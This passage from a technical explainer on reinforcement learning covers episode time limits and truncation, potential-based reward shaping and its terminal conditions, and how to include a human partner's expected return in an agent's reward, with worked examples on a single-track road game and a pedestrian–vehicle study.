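The two-by-six grid has 12 squares, so there are 12 × 12 = 144 pairs of positions. A 50-step clock raises this to 7,200 states. Only about 100 of the pairs can occur while both players are driving, which leaves about 5,000 states. If the state also includes both players' previous positions, there are 576 combinations, or 28,800 states with the clock.

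Value iteration needs almost no extra computation to account for the number of steps left. If the values start at zero and the human model doesn't depend on the time step, the table after the k-th sweep contains the best expected return with k steps left. The designer only has to keep all 50 tables and read off the best action from the one that matches the number of steps left.

The human model is a bigger problem if it depends on the exact time, because the recorded games are then spread over up to 50 times as many cases. A model with a coarser clock, such as one that separates the last ten steps from all earlier ones, would need much less data.

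### When the limit exists only in training

Many programs stop each training episode after a fixed number of steps, even though the task has no deadline. Stopping regularly gives the agent a wider range of starting situations, and it prevents the agent from wandering in circles for ever. The clock shouldn't be part of the task here, because the agent will have to carry on past the cut-off when people use it. Pardo and colleagues instead add an estimate of the later value at the cut-off. After a step with reward r that leads to state s′, the learning target is

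- r if the task has really ended,
- r + γ · v(s′) otherwise, including at a cut-off.

One test shows the difference between a time limit that is part of the task and one that exists only in training. An agent on a small grid had three steps to reach a goal worth 50 points in one corner or a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner, and it lost a point for each move. When the agent could see how much time was left, it learned to go to the nearest goal if it could get there in time and otherwise to stay put, which is right if the limit is real. When training instead included an estimate of future reward at the cut-off, the agent learned to head for the 50 points from everywhere, which is right if the limit exists only in training. With neither, it always went for the nearest goal, even when it couldn't get there in time.

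In a 2017 workshop version of the paper, Pardo and colleagues trained the hopping robot on episodes of at most 200 steps and then let it run for up to a million. With estimates at the cut-off, it kept hopping for the full million steps on seven occasions across 40 training runs. Without them, it lasted at most 7,238 steps. In a task where a ball pushes a cube to a series of targets, the best scores were 36 targets with the estimates and 21 without. Average performance improved as well as these best results. *Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) confirmed the benefit with a different learning algorithm. As one would expect, the gains were largest for two simulated robots that often reached the time limit.

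### Current practice

Older software often made this mistake easy. Gymnasium, a common interface between learning programs and their tasks, grew out of a library that used a single signal, "done", for both real endings and cut-offs. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that in July 2022 only one of the top four search results for a tutorial on deep Q-networks handled cut-offs correctly. Gymnasium now returns a separate signal for each. According to the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, a time limit that belongs to the task counts as a real ending, and the agent's observation must then include the remaining time.

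By 2026 the rule was well established. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes estimation at cut-offs as standard practice. *rl-triton* (2026), a library of fast routines for assigning credit to past actions, builds in the distinction. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) ranks it as the most consequential implementation detail.

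Time limits still cause trouble. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025) compared several versions of PPO and traced differences in performance to different limits on episode length. Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, list mishandled cut-offs among the reasons soft actor-critic, an algorithm that reuses old experience, had lagged behind PPO in training walking robots. Their corrected version matched or beat PPO across seven robots, but they also made three other changes, so the result doesn't show how much fixing the cut-offs contributed.

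### Cut-offs with two players

When the human's outcome counts, a training cut-off interrupts her game as well as the agent's. Suppose the cars have passed each other, the agent is two moves from home, and the human needs three advances with p = 0.5. Ignoring the discount, the agent can expect another 29 points and the human 25. For SARL, the later value is therefore

0.13 × 29 + 0.87 × 25 = 25.52

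If the estimate covered only the agent's own return, it would be 3.77. The agent would then undervalue positions where the human still has steps left, because training would sometimes stop before she collected her points.

A single value function learned for the weighted reward automatically includes both players' returns, but if the designer estimates the two returns separately, the right values depend on how the episode ends.

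| How the episode ends | Agent's later return | Human's later return |
|---|---|---|
| The players crash | 0 | 0 |
| The agent arrives first | 0 | V_H, from the human model |
| Training stops while both are driving | Estimate | Estimate |
| The game's own time limit runs out | 0 | 0 |

The last row assumes that the limit applies to both players. If a delivery robot's shift ends while a resident is still on the road, the robot's return from then on is zero, but the resident's isn't.

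While both players are driving, the human's later return also depends on how the agent will behave, which changes as the agent learns. An estimate saved early in training may be based on the agent blocking her, even though it has since learned to pull over. Sabatini and colleagues had a similar problem with saved estimates of their robots' own returns, so they stored the state in which each episode stopped, before the simulator reset it, and recalculated the estimate whenever they used it again. Once the agent has arrived, the human's return depends only on the human model, so the designer can calculate it once.

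Another option is to continue the episode until the rewards left out are too small to matter. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that stopping after m extra steps omits at most r_max · γ^m / (1 − γ), where r_max is the largest reward per step. If r_max is 30 points and the tolerance is 0.1, this requires 76 extra steps at γ = 0.9 and about 12,600 at γ = 0.999. The bound greatly overestimates the steps needed on the road, because the human collects her 30 points only once. If she needs three advances and makes each with probability 0.5, the chance that she is still driving after 50 steps is about one in a trillion.

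## Whether the added reward changes the best policy

An estimate of the human's later return can also serve as a hint. Learning programs are slow to discover which moves lead to a distant reward, so designers often add small rewards for apparent progress. These added rewards can backfire. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias et al., 2024) cites the example of a bicycle-riding robot that earned points for moving towards a goal and learned to ride in small circles, earning points on every lap without reaching the goal. A hint should speed up learning without changing the best policy, whereas a reward for the human's outcome is meant to change it. The same estimate can serve either purpose, depending on how it is treated at the end of the episode.

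### Rewards that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out what form a safe hint must take. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a function that gives each state a number, and adds this reward to every move from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose an episode passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. The added rewards, discounted and summed from t = 0 to T − 1, come to

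Σ γ^t · [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = Σ [γ^(t+1) · Φ(s_{t+1}) − γ^t · Φ(s_t)]

Each step adds a term that the next step subtracts again. Only the last addition and the first subtraction remain:

γ^T · Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The agent can't influence Φ(s₀), because it is already in s₀ when it makes its first choice, and the same holds for any later state if the sum starts there. When the episode never ends, γ is below 1, and Φ is bounded, the other term shrinks to zero. The added reward then changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action doesn't change. The cyclist would gain nothing from riding a lap, because the lap ends at the same potential as it started.

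Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. For any other change to the reward, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number, there is some MDP in which the new best policy is worse than the old one under the original reward. The change may still be harmless in a particular MDP.

A potential can still change how fast the agent learns. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with these added rewards makes the same updates as one that gets no added rewards but starts with Q-values higher by Φ. The potential acts as a first guess at the Q-values, which the agent corrects as it gains experience.

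Even a perfect guess of the optimal values doesn't guarantee fast learning. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) used the true optimal values as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid. Every optimal move then earns a total reward of zero, and every other move earns less. An agent whose Q-values started at 0.01 learned quickly, but agents whose Q-values started at −1 or 1 had still not settled on a good policy after 100,000 training steps.

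### Why the potential must be zero at the end

If episodes end, the term γ^T · Φ(s_T) doesn't vanish, and the agent can influence it by choosing where to finish. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two exits. One pays nothing and has a potential of 1,000. The other pays 100 and has a potential of 10. The state before them has a potential of zero, so the agent compares

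1,000γ with 100 + 10γ

It picks the worthless exit whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.10, which covers nearly every discount factor in use.

Grześ had earlier suggested dropping the added reward on the final move. This only shifts the problem back one step, because the sum of added rewards then ends with γ^(T−1) · Φ(s_{T−1}), and the agent can choose its second-last state too. The 2017 solution keeps the added reward on the final move but sets the potential of the final state to zero. The last move's added reward then cancels that term, so the added rewards in every episode sum to −Φ(s₀).

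Adding the same constant to every reward breaks this rule. Müller and Kudenko point out that a constant c corresponds to a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state, including terminal ones. Suppose a designer adds 2 points to every step on the single-track road, where γ = 0.999, to make the rewards more positive. The corresponding potential is −2,000, so the last move would have to earn 2,000 extra points instead of 2 to leave the policy unchanged. Without that bonus, a selfish agent gains a point for each step it waits, up to 1,000 in total, so it never drives home for 32 points.

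Müller and Kudenko also require a potential of zero where training cuts an episode off. That is right if the agent treats the cut-off as an ending. But if it adds an estimate of later value there, as Pardo and colleagues recommend, the potential should stay. The later value in the task with added rewards is v(s′) − Φ(s′), so the two parts combine to

γΦ(s′) + γ · [v(s′) − Φ(s′)] = γ · v(s′)

which is the correct later value. Setting Φ(s′) to zero in the added reward alone would make the total too low by γΦ(s′).

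### The human's later return as a potential

Now let the potential be a multiple of the human's expected later return, Φ(s) = (1 − β) · V_H(s), with a value of zero at the end of the episode. The added rewards then total −(1 − β) · V_H(s₀) whatever return the human actually gets, so the best policy is still the selfish one.

If the designer keeps the final value instead, the total is

γ^T · (1 − β) · V_H(s_T) − (1 − β) · V_H(s₀)

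The first part is exactly the terminal reward for a human who is still on the road when the agent arrives, and the rest is a constant. An agent meant to take into account what happens to the human after it leaves therefore needs this terminal reward, which shaping theorists treat as an error.

The agent also needs the rewards she collects before then. With both, it receives

(1 − β) · [r_H + γV_H(s′) − V_H(s)]

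at each step, and these amounts add up to 1 − β times the difference between her whole outcome and what she could expect at the start. The table shows the totals for three ways the nose-to-nose meeting can end, before multiplying by 1 − β and without discounting. It assumes that V_H is 27 at the start, halfway between her scores for going first and going second.

| What happens | Zero at the end | Final value kept | Final value kept, plus her rewards |
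|---|---|---|---|
| She pulls over and the agent goes first | −27 | 2 | −1 |
| The agent pulls over and she goes first | −27 | −27 | 1 |
| They crash | −27 | −27 | −127 |

With zero at the end, all three endings score the same. The final value on its own ranks them wrongly. It favours going first, because she then still has 29 points to come, and it gives her crash the same score as her safe arrival, because she has nothing left to collect after either. Only the last column matches her own ranking of the endings.

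This changes the agent's choice at SARL's weight of β = 0.13. If she cooperates, the agent scores 28 for going first and 26 for pulling over. Multiplying these scores by 0.13 and adding 0.87 times the last column gives 2.77 for going first and 4.25 for pulling over. Pulling over leads by 1.48, the same gap as under SARL's full objective (27.74 against 26.26). With zero at the end, going first would lead by 0.26, as it does for a selfish agent.

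Spreading the added reward over the episode in this way lets the agent learn at once whether a move has improved or harmed the human's prospects, rather than when it arrives home. The intermediate estimates of V_H don't have to be accurate, because they cancel in the sum, leaving only the first and last values. This helps because V_H is hard to estimate while both players are still driving.

The construction is consistent with the theory of shaping. It is equivalent to adding a terminal reward to the weighted objective, then shaping with a potential that ends at zero. The shaping leaves the best policy for the weighted objective unchanged, but that policy can differ from the selfish one.

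### Which added reward a designer wants

Adding the human's weighted score to the agent's reward changes the problem the agent solves. The human's score on the road can be 28, 26 or −100 depending on what the agent does. A potential that ends at zero can't produce these differences, because it adds the same total to every episode from a given start.

The added reward doesn't always change the best policy. In the Overcooked kitchen, both cooks receive the same points, so adding the human's reward only multiplies the total. In the Craft-World experiment with simultaneous rewards, the first agent kept the key for itself at any caring coefficient below 1/90. A designer who wants considerate behaviour should therefore check that the coefficient is large enough to produce it.

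A designer who trusts the human model and cares only about the agent's score should use a potential that ends at zero, if they use one at all. An estimate of the agent's own later return would make a better potential than an estimate of the human's, which might at first teach the agent to do favours that it then has to unlearn. With value iteration on a grid as small as the road, either potential would save little learning time.

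A designer who cares about the human needs an added reward that includes her rewards and her later return, without the two cancelling out. SARL needs the same, even though its purpose is selfish, because if the added reward left the best policy unchanged, SARL would have the same policy as the self-interested planner.

Sometimes a designer wants an added reward to guide training strongly without changing the final policy. Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, keep non-zero final potentials because, when only reaching a goal earns a reward, a final potential of zero gives all failed episodes from the same start the same total, however close they came to the goal. Non-zero final potentials can change the best policy, so their agent runs two learners on the same experience. The first receives the added reward and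 chooses the moves, while the second receives only the original reward and supplies the final policy. This recovers the original best policy, so a designer who added the human's outcome to the reward because they care about the human would have to keep the first learner's policy instead.

### Potentials that change during training

The human's expected return changes whenever the designer refits the human model or the agent learns a new policy. The added rewards still cancel if the amount subtracted when the agent leaves a state equals the amount added when it arrived. Suppose the agent receives 20 points for reaching a state, and the designer then raises the estimate for that state to 25. The next move should still subtract 20. If it subtracts 25, the agent loses 5 points that have nothing to do with what it did. Forbes and colleagues credit Devlin and Kudenko (2012) with the general result,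 in which the potential depends on time as well as state.

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, extend this to potentials that depend on anything in the training history, such as a bonus for exploring unfamiliar places. If N is the final step, the added reward from step t onwards sums to γ^(N−t) · Φ_N − Φ_t. They prove that the best policies stay the same if the expected value of this sum doesn't depend on the action at step t. This holds, for example, when the final potential is zero and Φ_t doesn't depend on the action. It also holds when both terms depend on the action but their effects cancel.

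Their method adds an arbitrary bonus unchanged at every step except the last, where it subtracts the accumulated bonus. In two small grid worlds, it stopped agents from settling on policies that pursued the bonus, and it sometimes sped up training. The guarantee that the best policy stays the same requires that the bonus for a step doesn't depend on what the agent does later, which rules out most rewards for the agent's own empowerment. If the bonus were the human's reward, the method would subtract all the reward the agent had received for helping her at the last step.

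The ending can also interfere with learning even when it doesn't affect the best policy. Müller and Kudenko shift the potential by a constant to make early learning more efficient, but they have to leave terminal states out of the shift. During training, this can make every ending look very good or very bad, whether or not it is the goal. They expect their method to be less useful when episodes are short, as they are on the road, where a smooth game lasts seven moves.

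*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) surveys twelve families of methods whose rewards change during training. It does not settle how fast such a reward can change before learning becomes unstable. A designer who keeps updating V_H has no general assurance that the agent will find the best policy, even when the added reward leaves that policy unchanged in theory.

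### When several players learn

If the human also adapts, there may be no single best policy to preserve, but the designer can check whether the equilibria stay the same. According to Grześ, Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2011 that potential-based shaping preserves the set of Nash equilibria when all agents use the same potential. A second group independently proved the same result for agents that each have their own potential. The second version suits an agent that plays with a person, because the person doesn't receive the agent's added reward and so has a potential of zero.

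The potential assigned to endings matters here too. In a coordination game that Grześ uses, the first of two players chooses between a safe branch worth 9 points and a branch where the score depends on whether the two players' actions match. A match scores 10 and a mismatch −10, so no equilibrium ends in a mismatch. Suppose there is no discounting, and the potential is 30 at the mismatched ending and zero in every other state. A mismatch would then be worth 20, and two players who had agreed to mismatch would have no reason to change. Setting the potential to zero at every ending removes this false equilibrium.

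Preserving the set of equilibria doesn't determine which one the players reach. If a potential based on the human's return makes a learning agent pull over in its first games on the road, the agent may end up always yielding, like the delivery robot in the town. A different potential might lead to the other equilibrium. The human's outcome could therefore affect who ends up yielding, even when it cancels out of the agent's total.

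### Pedestrians and vehicles

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, used predicted outcomes as step-by-step rewards in a game much like the single-track road. A pedestrian and a vehicle approach a crossing on fixed paths, and each player controls only their own speed. Both start with 50 points and lose points for speeding up or slowing down. Whoever crosses first gets another 50. If they crash, the vehicle instead scores −100 and the pedestrian −150.

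The researchers recorded 3,456 games between pairs drawn from 96 people. In the best ones, it was clear early who would go first, one player claimed priority while the other gave way, and the order tended to follow the players' starting positions and speeds. Yang and colleagues wrote these patterns into the instructions for a large language model. Because the model was too slow to play live, they trained small networks to imitate its decisions. Another 24 people then played 18 games with each of four such networks, believing their opponents were the other participants or a simple program.

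Yang and colleagues mostly report ratios between scores. The averages below are rough estimates based on those ratios and the average of 68 points that people earned with the norm-following agent.

| Instructions to the language model | Agent's score | Human's score |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the game only | 21 | 9 |
| Infer the other player's intentions first | 48 | 32 |
| Fear a collision more than you value crossing | 47 | 60 |
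| Follow the norms | 52 | 68 |
| For comparison: two people | 42 | 42 |

Following the norms worked best for both players, and people gained more from it than the agent did. The main result is a nearly fourfold rise in the combined score, but that ratio depends on the 50 free points each player starts with. The combined score was only 12 per cent higher with the norm-following agent than with the collision-averse one, so avoiding crashes probably accounts for much of the improvement. The norm-following model also received running measures of uncertainty and of each player's apparent selfishness, which the other three models did not.

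None of these four agents learned from an added reward. For that, Yang and colleagues trained two more agents by reinforcement learning with γ = 0.99. A network predicted the chances that the pedestrian would go first, that the vehicle would, or that they would crash, and these gave each player's expected score. At the end of a game, both agents received 0.02 times their own actual score. One of them, the social agent, also received

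0.0001 · (W_{t+1} − W_t)

at each step, where W is the sum of the two players' expected scores.

This reward doesn't meet the conditions for leaving the best policy unchanged. The difference lacks the factor γ, so at every step the agent receives an extra 1 per cent of W_{t+1}, scaled by 0.0001, compared with proper shaping. The formula also doesn't set the last prediction to zero, so that prediction remains in the total. The social agent's further penalties, for uncertainty and for clashing priorities, aren't differences of a potential. This isn't a flaw in the design, because Yang and colleagues wanted the agent to behave differently.

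The term does little for the human, however. Passing first counts as 100 points and passing second as 50, so W is 150 whenever the players avoid a crash, and −250 if they crash. In general,

W = 150 − 400 · P(crash)

The agent therefore gains nothing from this term by letting the human go first. Even a change from a certain crash to certain safety adds only 0.04, the same as two points of the agent's own score. A separate penalty on the predicted chance of a crash has a larger effect. When that chance is 0.15, the penalty lowers the social agent's reward by 0.045 over ten steps.

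The two trained agents played only against other programs. In a tournament of ten agents, with 1,000 games for each pairing in each role, the social agent had the highest individual score and the highest combined score. During training, its predicted chance of a crash fell to about 0.05, while the other agent's stayed at about 0.15. But the social agent's reward also had several extra terms and a crash penalty twice as heavy, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of rewarding changes in W. A clearer test would train the social agent twice with the factor γ restored, once with the final prediction kept and once with it set to zero. If both runs found their best policies, any difference would come from the predicted outcome itself and not from faster learning.
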